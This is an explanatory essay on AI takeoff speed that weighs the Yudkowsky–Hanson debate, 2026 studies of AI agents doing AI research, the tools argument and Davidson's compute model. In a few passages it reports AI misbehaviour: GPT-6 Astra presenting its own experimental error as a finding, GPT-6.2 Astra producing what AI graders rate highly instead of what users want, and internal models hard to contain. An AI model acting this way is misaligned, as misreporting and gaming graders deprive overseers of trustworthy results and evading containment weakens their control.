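Most of this would matter less if human ability covered only a narrow range. Yudkowsky argued that it does in *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences. People tend to imagine intelligence as a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. He drew a much longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left and a lot of empty space to the right. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain structures, perhaps with a few small genetic differences, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both. When he showed this line to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in 2006, Hofstadter thought Einstein belonged far to the right.

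If Yudkowsky's picture is correct and progress along the line is steady, an AI that matches the average human will soon match the best humans. It would then matter little in practice whether replacing researchers takes an average human's skills or the best human's.

The essay is about how much designs differ, though, and a small difference might still take a long time to find. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay says that small changes to a brain can have huge effects on behaviour, but predicts that hardware limits would make the step from human-level AI to something far beyond humanity take at least years. Yudkowsky later conceded that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, but added that the delay was about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history.

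A bigger difficulty is that recent models don't occupy one point on the line. They recall facts better than Einstein but are worse than the village idiot at remembering what happened the day before. One explanation is that vast knowledge, including knowledge of how to solve problems, can make up for mediocre reasoning. If so, how capable a model appears at a task depends heavily on how much its training data covered that task.

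The economist Robin Hanson, who had spent nine years as an AI researcher, disputed the idea that design matters so much. He thought intelligence meant being good at many mental tasks, which requires many good parts that people have to improve one by one. He had never seen one reasonable choice of overall architecture make a huge difference over another, and thought that getting many details right mattered far more. He explained the gap between humans and chimpanzees similarly, arguing that a modest change let people pass on what they learned and that culture produced the rest of the gap. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay gives some support for this, noting that the brains of human ancestors had already reached about four times a chimpanzee's volume before language, cooking or farming.

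Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side because it had a simpler architecture than earlier versions, used no hand-designed features, and played better. Hanson replied that it was one more simple, general tool, like the methods computers use to sort lists, and that broad ability still comes from combining many such tools in complicated ways. Go is also a very narrow task compared with everything an economy does. Even in games, a specialized system can outperform a general one. DeepMind's general program for Atari video games played Ms. Pac-Man below human level in 2015, and two years later Microsoft researchers beat the game with a system built specifically for it.

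The evidence from language models partly supports both views. One general design handles translation, programming and mathematics without the separate specialised parts that Hanson's account would suggest. But it needed an enormous amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any records of human games. *From AGI to ASI* also attributes most of the gains in algorithmic efficiency to the accumulation of many small changes, rather than to a few breakthroughs like the Transformer.

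How the last weak skills catch up depends on who is right. If they are weak for separate reasons, developers will have to fix them one at a time, and people will leave AI research gradually as each gap closes. If they share a cause, one design change could improve several at once. The most likely shared cause is the inability to learn on the job, because an AI that learned from its own experiments might also get better at choosing the next ones. In August 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that this problem was easier than it seemed, while Patel had argued that solving it would take more than a few years. So far, the progress with written notes looks more like Hanson's accumulation of details, but a better design could still make the notes unnecessary.

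## Which parts of AI research people still do better

In 2026, AI companies and outside researchers tested AI on several parts of AI research. Agents can now write most of the code and run experiments for days without help. They are much worse at deciding which experiments are worth running and what the results mean.

### Writing code

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model directed more than 1,000 subagents, each handling part of the job, around the clock for eight days. The system starts on a laptop and has its own disk, keyboard and network drivers, a login screen and an installer. No programmer could write this alone in eight days. But the task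 suits a model rather well, because operating systems are well documented and anyone can see whether one starts.

An AI company's own code is less standard. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks its agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents during that time. The figures understate how much the models improved if researchers handed over harder tasks as they came to trust the agents, and overstate it if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents get wrong.

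The rates vary widely by type of work. The table adds figures from two news reports on the same study, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are single tasks.

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Success rate without help |
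|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Programming is surprisingly at the bottom of the table, since it is supposed to be what AI does best. One likely reason is that code for running finished models has to be fast on particular chips and fit into a large private codebase that the agent knows only from what it reads during the task. Another is that the table counts only work completed without help, so an agent that does most of a task and then needs a correction counts as a failure, even if it has saved the researcher a day.

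OpenAI's researchers seem to prefer these agents to human help. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), 27 of 28 would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. But the researchers also think they judge code quality better than the agents do, and TechRadar mentions work that looks complete but needs substantial correction.

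### Running experiments

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tests whether an agent can carry out a whole research project. In its method, called shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper without seeing the paper, and that paper's authors then grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

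The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. One is about whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other is about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. These models become less accurate when new data differ too much from the examples they were given. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data change harmlessly, and that works without the correct answers for the new data.

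The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for using the model, additional credit for chips to run experiments on, and full web access. The papers' authors helped set these budgets and thought them sufficient.

The agents did practically all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People fixed one bug in the software connecting the model to its tools, extended the deadline by adding a sixth day and asked for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

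The authors still rejected both papers, giving the one on personality 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the one on the alarm 1 out of 6 ("strong reject"). NeurIPS reviewers also reject most human submissions, but the complaints here were mainly about the agents' choices. The agents tested their ideas on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, then drew conclusions the evidence didn't support.

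### Choosing what to work on

Because people chose the question, the shadow evaluation doesn't test whether an agent could find a good one. The agents did have to choose an approach, and they began well. Both graders thought the first hypotheses resembled the graders' own early ideas. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI. The models could likewise suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

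The agents in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) also chose their own questions. Two AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, reviewed the five resulting papers twice each. Gemini's scores averaged 4.4 out of 5 for correctness and 3.0 for novelty, and Muse Wonder's averaged 3.8 and 2.2. Gemini rated all five papers good enough for a workshop, which has lower standards than a main conference, and Muse Wonder rated none good enough for the main conference.

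In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewing model rated the main answer as partly predictable from the study's design. A question with a predictable answer is a safe choice for an agent that has to produce a correct paper, but a researcher learns little from it. AI reviewers could be poor judges of novelty, but two different models found the same strengths and weaknesses, which gives the reviews some credibility.

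Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "led" refers to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, where a person still has to decide what to request. An AI at level 5 would identify the problem itself, and Anthropic found no area of its work where Claude had reached that level.

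Anthropic based the estimate on its own models' ratings of internal records, including workplace messages on Slack. The company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes. The records could also skew the estimate, because decisions tend to leave less of a trace than tasks. If a researcher considers an idea on the way to the office and drops it, there is no Slack message to rate. The estimate may therefore miss some of the work at which people are most useful and overstate Claude's share.

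OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the researchers who work on pretraining (the long first stage of training) credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, Infobae reports. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers who work on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named.

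People may remember their own part in a conversation better than the agent's, so these accounts could give people too much credit. The change between the two models is still interesting because it happened within about two months. One pretraining researcher thinks he is still better at telling which ideas deserve attention, but has no confidence that this will last.

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an industry-wide report by the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026), concludes that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Agents that choose a question for one paper don't count, because setting an agenda means deciding what a company's staff and chips will do for months. The conclusion covers only disclosed systems. Companies don't systematically report how much of a model's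 improvement comes from an AI's ideas, so outsiders would not necessarily know if an unreleased system had begun to set an agenda.

### Abandoning dead ends

In the shadow evaluation, the agents gave up on their best ideas too early and kept working on failing projects for too long. Kirgis and colleagues used the agents' logs to reconstruct how this happened.

The agent working on personality had set aside 42 hours to explore and planned to compare three methods. It tried one, saw some basic positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. The agent working on the alarm considered and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. It still had 110 hours before its original deadline, but instead of looking for a seventh approach, it argued that the kind of alarm it was trying to build could not beat simpler methods. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded this paper, called it "a huge leap"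 to draw that conclusion from a few failed attempts.

A little arithmetic shows why the quick tests were a poor reason to give up. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being right, and a small experiment would detect the effect only 20% of the time if it were real. Suppose also that the experiment gives a false positive 5% of the time if the idea is wrong. After a negative result, the chance that the idea is right is still

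(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 27%.

The researcher has learned almost nothing from the experiment. If it were large enough to detect a real effect 90% of the time, a negative result would lower the chance that her idea is right to about 4%, and she could reasonably drop it. The agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses and tested each one weakly, so they tended to end up with the least interesting one.

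After that, the agents stuck with the same approach. They repeatedly sent drafts to AI reviewers, and their own reviewing subagent never accepted one. They responded by adding caveats and claiming less. They could have started again using new subagents with no information about the failed approach, but they rarely did, even though they used subagents all the time for other purposes. One agent declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. R&D World reports that they spent $1,130 and $1,235, well under half the budget.

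The agents were better at correcting smaller mistakes. When a result on a second model seemed to overturn the alarm paper's conclusion, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results to make their papers more impressive, although seven of eleven collaborators had expected them to select favourable results. If anything, the agents were too willing to report that nothing had worked.

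Two rejected papers are only limited evidence of how well AI does research. The human authors had months, and nobody tested what a person could do in the agents' six days. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to submit something, which may have pushed them towards papers about negative results. Some of the study's main authors are also known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely any time soon, as they acknowledge.

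An agent that stops early with most of its budget unspent would probably not have done much better with another month, so the objection about time is weak. The other objections are harder to dismiss, but the agents' own AI reviewers also found the papers inadequate, for many of the same reasons.

A more serious limitation is that the models are out of date. The team repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. Several models are now stronger than both. The team couldn't properly test Claude Fable 5, which was stronger even then, because Anthropic had limited what it would do in frontier AI research. They did ask it to use logs of earlier failures to improve the agents' instructions and tools. It made sweeping changes based on a single example,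 a mistake much like rejecting a hypothesis after one small test.

### Judging results

Epoch AI's tests are more recent and closer to ordinary office work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other's work. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

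Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't put the models 65% of the way to replacing anyone, because the requirements they met may have been the easy ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A person could easily set the limit too low as well, but a decent researcher who saw that a fifth of her runs were empty would suspect a problem with the experiment before blaming the models.

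Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on its index of general capability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task. Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, the score of Anthropic's best public model rose 17 points within weeks, while that of OpenAI's did not rise. The two new models score about the same on the index, so its benchmarks barely measure whatever Fable got better at.

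In research tasks, the models still tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This last weakness could make the others hard to fix, because a model that doesn't recognize better work is unlikely to replace its own with it.

The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluation were more critical. They raised many of the objections that the human graders later raised, including the hand-picked data. But they listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. When different reviewing tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the reviewers may not have been good judges, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would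 have been right both times.

People are not especially reliable judges of research either. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently review the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. So an AI could match the average reviewer without being a very good judge. Matching a researcher who has worked on the question for months would be harder, and at an AI company the person who decides what goes into the next model has usually done so.

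### How much depends on being able to check

In mathematics, meanwhile, thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. The original proof was 17.4 million lines long, too long for anyone to verify by reading, but it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines.

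AI can do this and still fail to write an acceptable conference paper, even though finding such a proof must also involve choosing between approaches and abandoning many that don't work. The difference may be that a failed proof can't pass for a successful one, because Lean rejects a flawed argument whatever caveats are added. The agent working on the alarm could finish its paper whatever happened. When it failed at the task, it wrote about why the task couldn't be done, which in mathematics it would have had to prove.

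The same explanation fits Anthropic's April experiment on weak supervisors, in which agents did far better than two human researchers. The agents had a score to improve, and every failed idea showed up as a low score. Two people working for a week are a modest baseline, but the agents used a model that is now outdated, so the gap would probably be larger today.

AI tests are also more likely to cover work that is easy to check, because a computer can mark it. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this makes AI look more capable than it is in practice. He points out that between June and October, the length of real work tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time at the company grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or METR's benchmark trend would predict.

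Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's agents succeed at only 25% of tasks involving the code that serves finished models to users, even though engineers can run and time that code, but at 69% of communication tasks, where quality is largely a matter of opinion. This may be partly because the summaries researchers ask for are easier to produce. Familiarity probably matters too, since a model has seen many summaries and very little of OpenAI's private code.

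The agents in the shadow evaluation did have a check of sorts. Their reviewers kept telling them the papers weren't good enough, but the agents carried on regardless. So practice in responding to a check during training may matter more than having one during the task. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers prove reliable, developers could use their verdicts as a training signal, and progress might then be quick.

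That depends on the reviewers being hard to fool. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. He finds that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what it was supposed to do. Training against AI reviewers could encourage more of this behavior, producing papers that the reviewers rate more highly but that are no more useful. A proof checker is much harder to fool, but nothing comparable can check whether an experiment was worth doing.

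Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their research resembles the NeurIPS questions and how much consists of improving a number, though quite a lot may be the second kind. The researcher who wants her model to skip useless comparisons between words can measure how much computation she saves and how much quality she loses, and an agent could try a thousand versions of her idea overnight. The failures in the shadow evaluation may hardly matter for that kind of work. They matter more when she has to decide whether to trust a result from small models, because she may not discover a mistake until the company has used weeks of compute on a large one.

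## Whether progress must pass through a series of better tools

An agent that tries a thousand versions of an idea overnight makes the researcher who reads the results more productive. The next AI will have to outperform her and that agent together, and the one after that will have to outperform her and a better agent. If people use each generation of AI as a tool before the next one exists, the performance that a new AI has to beat keeps rising. Many people who expect a gradual takeoff start from this observation.

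### What programmers already have

The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay quotes a comment by HungryHobo, the programmer who had doubted that an AI would be good at writing software just because it is software itself. HungryHobo argued that anything people could program into a near-human AI to help it develop software would probably already be in ordinary programmers' tools.

HungryHobo was reasoning from experience. Better ways to analyse code soon turn up in programming languages, libraries and editors, but programming hasn't become easy, because customers want more complicated programs. About the same proportion of software projects fail as before. Every few months somebody announces a tool that is supposed to let anyone do a programmer's job, and ten years later programmers are paid to fix what people built with it.

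The comment was part of a discussion of a chart by Brian Tomasik, who also wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay. The chart showed the views of 16 people, and those who had worked longer in commercial software tended to expect a slower takeoff. A hand-picked sample this small is weak evidence. Another participant suggested that programmers may be biased, because they know how hard software is to improve but have no experience of how much a very capable AI could contribute.

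In Tomasik's version, human intelligence is 1 and a human-level AI that can build smarter AI is 2. He pictures "dumb" software tools taking people to 1.1, then 1.2, then 1.3, rather than a single jump from 1 to 2. He credits the idea to Ramez Naam. According to Vinding, Naam argued in 2010 that machines designing machines would be less of a break from the past than it sounds, since people already use their latest technology to build the next generation.

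Tomasik applied this to reading. Nick Bostrom had suggested that an AI might leap ahead once it could read well enough to absorb the internet. Tomasik replied that before an AI could read like a ten-year-old, there would be one that read like a six-year-old, and its makers would already have given it the internet to read. Companies tend to turn even modest gains into products because they may be enough to win a market.

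Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that for most things people want to build, a slightly worse version is easier to build and almost as useful. So if many people are trying, somebody will build the worse version first. In his view, a company could seem to make a sudden leap only if it had spent years ignoring obvious ways to make money, which few companies in a competitive industry do.

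### How far tools raise the bar

The size of the effect depends on how quickly people get the tools. Suppose a person produces 10 units of work a day without AI, while an AI working alone produces 1 unit and doubles its output every year. The AI overtakes the unaided person after 3.3 years. If the person can use a year-old version of the AI, and their outputs simply add up, the newest AI has to reach 20 units a day to overtake the two combined, because the person still produces 10 and the old version produces another 10.

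| AI that people can use | Years until the newest AI alone does better | Its output by then, relative to an unaided person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 1x |
| A year old | 4.3 | 2x |
| Six months old | 5.1 | 3.4x |
| One month old | 7.5 | 18x |
| The newest | Never | No limit |

In the last row the person always adds 10 units, but after ten years that is only 1% of the total. A company would probably stop employing her well before then, because working with her also takes time and money.

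Good tools delay the point at which AI beats people who have them, and the AI is much more capable by then. With month-old tools, the AI that wins does 18 times the work of an unaided person. The tools argument therefore gives some support to the view that the first AI able to replace researchers will be far above human level, although opponents of that view usually make the argument.

Better tools don't raise every threshold. Cotra's parity compares AI working alone with people working without AI, so better tools make it easier to reach. The tools argument matters for stricter thresholds, where AI must outperform people working with AI.

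### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

If tools can improve tools, a small group might in principle develop the whole series in private. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) discuss this possibility in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in posts from November 2008. Hanson imagines a venture capitalist reading a business plan from a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. The company plans to spend millions on improving them in a closed loop, selling almost nothing until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. It will then "take over the world". Hanson asks what would persuade the investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

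Hanson thinks loops of this kind are common but usually run out quickly. He counts at most three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Yudkowsky replied that the invention would have to be on the scale of brains, farming or industry. He would also distrust an UberTool that talked about return on investment, because people who really expected to take over the world wouldn't act that way.

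Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. His team was supposed to use each tool to make the next. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing, most of which the public would not use for decades. He had a head start, a skilled team and a good idea of what the tools should look like. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without displacing much.

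Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time to see modern software. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. If this is right, a company that keeps its tools to itself will improve them more slowly than one that sells them.

*Seq Rerun Engelbart* summarizes Yudkowsky's answer, which is that the mouse made people more productive, but not much more productive at finding further ways to raise productivity. A person inventing the next tool spends little of the day pointing at things on a screen, so better pointing hardly speeds up the invention. A commenter on *Recursion, Magic*, another of Yudkowsky's posts, found it hard to believe that modern computers make office workers only 10% more productive than 1950s equipment did, especially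 at making better computer tools.

Both explanations of Engelbart's failure seem partly right. A coding agent is much closer to Yudkowsky's case than Engelbart's mouse was, because it can write the code that trains its successor. But AI companies still depend on customers to find mistakes and pay for chips. A company that stopped selling in order to improve its models in private would need another way to pay for the chips.

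### Small steps, wide use and slow change

People who accept the tools argument often conclude that abilities grow in small steps, that everybody gets to use the resulting tools, and that change is slow. The argument directly supports only the claim about small steps.

Suppose a company's best model gets 5% better every week. Its staff never see a leap, but after a year the model is more than 12 times as good. If each 5% step took a year instead of a week, the same improvement would take 52 years. Customers see the same smooth progress as the staff if the company updates its product every week. If it releases a model twice a year, they see two jumps, each to a model about 3.6 times as good as the last. If it releases nothing, they see no progress.

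Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be fast by everyday standards. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes him as expecting world output to double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled in a single year. That means growth of about 19% a year, several times the world economy's rate in recent decades. He believed that weaker AI would transform the world before the most powerful AI arrived, so his "slow" takeoff involves more change early on than a "fast" one. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

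Yudkowsky also accepted a version of the small-steps view. Before any AI could completely hide what it was doing from its programmers, he wrote, there would be one that almost could, but it might come only two hours earlier. He thought, too, that a small improvement in ability can make an AI much more useful. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, clearly foreshadowed AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods.

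Whether tools spread depends on how the industry works. Hanson listed conditions that keep competitors close together, such as information leaks, common standards, and products whose quality depends on many small choices instead of a few crucial ones. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier innovations mainly because information leaked more. Yudkowsky gave more weight to how quickly a competitor can turn its output into better inputs for itself. He thought this explained why human brains took over and Engelbart didn't.

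The AI Futures Project cites an estimate that the best Chinese models are about four months behind the best American ones, and suspects that the true gap is larger. A four-month lead makes the leader's models about 26% more capable if abilities double every year, but 16 times as capable if they double every month. So even if tools spread as quickly as ever, faster progress can leave most people far behind.

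The strongest tools may also not be widely released. In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. These models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

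That is a serious problem for anyone who relies on wide use to give society time to adapt. Outsiders would have older tools and would judge progress by older models. Epoch AI's tests of real work, for example, covered only publicly available models.

But secrecy matters much less for the narrower question of when AI can replace AI researchers, because the researchers an internal model might replace are the people with access to it. Tomasik made this point about government projects, whose developers would still have almost-human AI to help them even if nobody else did. In the table above, a secretive company's staff are in the bottom row, while everyone else may be a year behind.

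### Davidson's estimate of the speed

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson tried to estimate how fast a series of small steps could go. He starts from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends with AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough chips to run the AI in place of everyone doing those tasks. AI at the starting point could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

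Davidson measured the distance between the two points in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If a new training method gets the same result from a tenth of the computation, effective compute rises tenfold. His best guess was that AI able to do everything would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20%, though he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

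The remaining question is mostly how fast progress would be. In a simple version of the model without help from AI, effective compute grows tenfold every two years, so a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. Modeling human research and investment more carefully lengthens this to about 12 years. When Davidson let AI gradually take over more of the research along the way, the time fell to about five years. When he ran the model many times with different assumptions, the median was about three years.

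| Share of simulations | Time from 20% to 100% of tasks is at most |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years |

Everything in Davidson's model improves continuously, so AI passes through a series of better tools, yet he still got a takeoff of about three years. He expected superintelligence to follow in less than another year. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* also distinguishes the takeoff of AI's capabilities from that of its impact on the world. If AI turned out to need 100,000 times less training compute than his median estimate, Davidson would give about a 40% chance to a capabilities takeoff of under a year.

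Davidson's model is now mainly of historical interest, because companies have begun to measure things he had to guess. For software and hardware research alone, the model's median time for AI to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to all of them was 4.3 years. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026 would put the company just past the starting point. But the measures differ, because people still direct the work that Claude leads, and Davidson's 20% referred to what AI could do across the whole field. Anthropic's figure was also rising fast, so it may not stay near 26% for long.

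Davidson's report does not account for a new kind of AI. It assumes that, with enough compute, people could have used the ideas of 2020 to train AI able to do every cognitive task, and that better algorithms only reduce the compute needed. It also leaves out delays in putting AI to use.

### Could a new kind of AI skip the steps?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that the useful intermediate versions may never exist. He expects language models to fall short of superintelligence, and a learning algorithm more like the human brain's to reach it. As evidence that a fairly simple, general method is possible, he points out that people invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design.

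Language models were useful early because they imitate human writing, which gave them a great deal of human knowledge almost at once. An algorithm that had to work things out for itself, like the game-playing program AlphaZero, would start from nothing. For a long time it would be worse than existing tools, and hardly anybody would use it. Better language models would make it harder for the new system to attract much attention or money, because it would first have to do something they couldn't.

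Byrnes thinks most of the work would be done by then. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human player took a lot of effort, but getting it far beyond that took very little more. He guesses that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, whereas AI 2027 allows for millions. That might take two years at most, and a single training run could conceivably be enough. He expects human-level AI of this kind to need only about one gaming graphics card, even for training. Its developers would therefore have little pressure to sell an early version, and an engineer's time would be better spent improving the system than turning it into a product.

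If Byrnes is right, Christiano's argument fails because the slightly worse version, though it would still come first, wouldn't be almost as useful. Byrnes considers the reply that speed and copying could make even a weak version useful. He answers that something would then have to keep the system from becoming superhuman for years after it became useful, and he can't see what would.

One candidate is feedback. AlphaZero could keep improving past human level because every game ended in a clear win, loss or draw. A system trying to become a better researcher has no such score for its choice of questions, and it might have to wait for experiments, as people do. People also learn without a perfect score, and Byrnes would say that the new algorithm would learn as they do, only faster. But then its speed would depend at least partly on how quickly real-world results arrive.

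Byrnes concedes that technologies with great profit potential rarely make a sudden leap that could have happened years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved despite a million-dollar prize, to show that clever people can miss a simple answer for a long time. AI has since found a proof, but even its shortened form is not a good example of a simple answer that people had missed.

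The proof fits less well with Byrnes's prediction that language models would remain research aids, like search engines, while people made the discoveries. If a language model can help settle a problem that hard, it might well help find the new algorithm he expects, and then even the new kind of AI would arrive through better tools. Byrnes replies that his concern is with what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

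*New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law to estimate roughly when a new kind of AI might arrive. If something has lasted *a* years, the rule gives a probability of *a*/(*a* + *t*) that it will last another *t*. The design behind language models is about nine years old, so the rule gives a 50% chance of an equally important successor within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, the broader approach that includes language models, it gives a 50% chance within about 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. The rule uses no information about AI except the dates, so it mainly shows that a new kind of system could arrive soon, but that we can't count on it.

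### What the tools have done so far

The tools argument fits the past few years at Anthropic fairly well. Staff used each generation of coding tools while the next was in development. In an October 2026 securities filing, the company reported that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September. It also reported that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Its earlier figure for the second quarter was eight times, so either output rose very quickly or the two figures measure different things.

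By Amdahl's law, an AI that instantly did 90% of the work of coding would make coding ten times as fast. No estimate of uplift at Anthropic is that high, because writing 90% of the code is much less than 90% of the work. People still decide what to build, and they still review the results.

Estimates of the uplift vary widely. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4x in the spring of 2026. A METR study measured between 1.04x and 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Staff surveys probably overestimate it, because an agent that produces a lot of code makes a day feel productive, and staff can't easily tell how long the work would have taken without it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project settled on 2x for coding. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole,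 which probably implies a higher figure for coding alone.

In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the uplift they reported rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, and that growth is more striking than the level. It could still be real if staff always exaggerate by about the same proportion. Part of it came from Claude Mythos Preview, an unusually strong model that was ahead of the company's long-term trend, so the steps haven't all been small, even for people inside the company.

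In 2022, Christiano predicted that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields. It is hard to say whether the pace has doubled, but he was right to expect large commercial use before AI could take over research. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about tenfold a year for several years while people were still directing the research.

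### From 2x to 20x

The AI Futures Project uses uplift to forecast the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lose its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its simplest method extrapolates uplift minus 1, which measures what AI contributes, because an uplift of 1x means AI adds nothing.

Kokotajlo's median guess is that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20x. To go from 2x to 20x, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings. He assumes each doubling takes five months, so the growth takes about 21 months. Counting from mid-2026, it ends in spring 2028.

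The surveys alone suggest much faster growth. Going from 1.25x to 4x multiplies uplift minus 1 by 12, which means it doubled every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months by treating Mythos Preview as if it had arrived when the long-term trend predicted. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because two colleagues he respects, Eli Lifland and Greenblatt, had the impression that growth was slower. The next table applies both doubling times to the different estimates of present uplift.

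| Uplift today | Doublings needed to reach 20x | At 5 months each | At 3.5 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 months | 31 months |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 months | 23 months |
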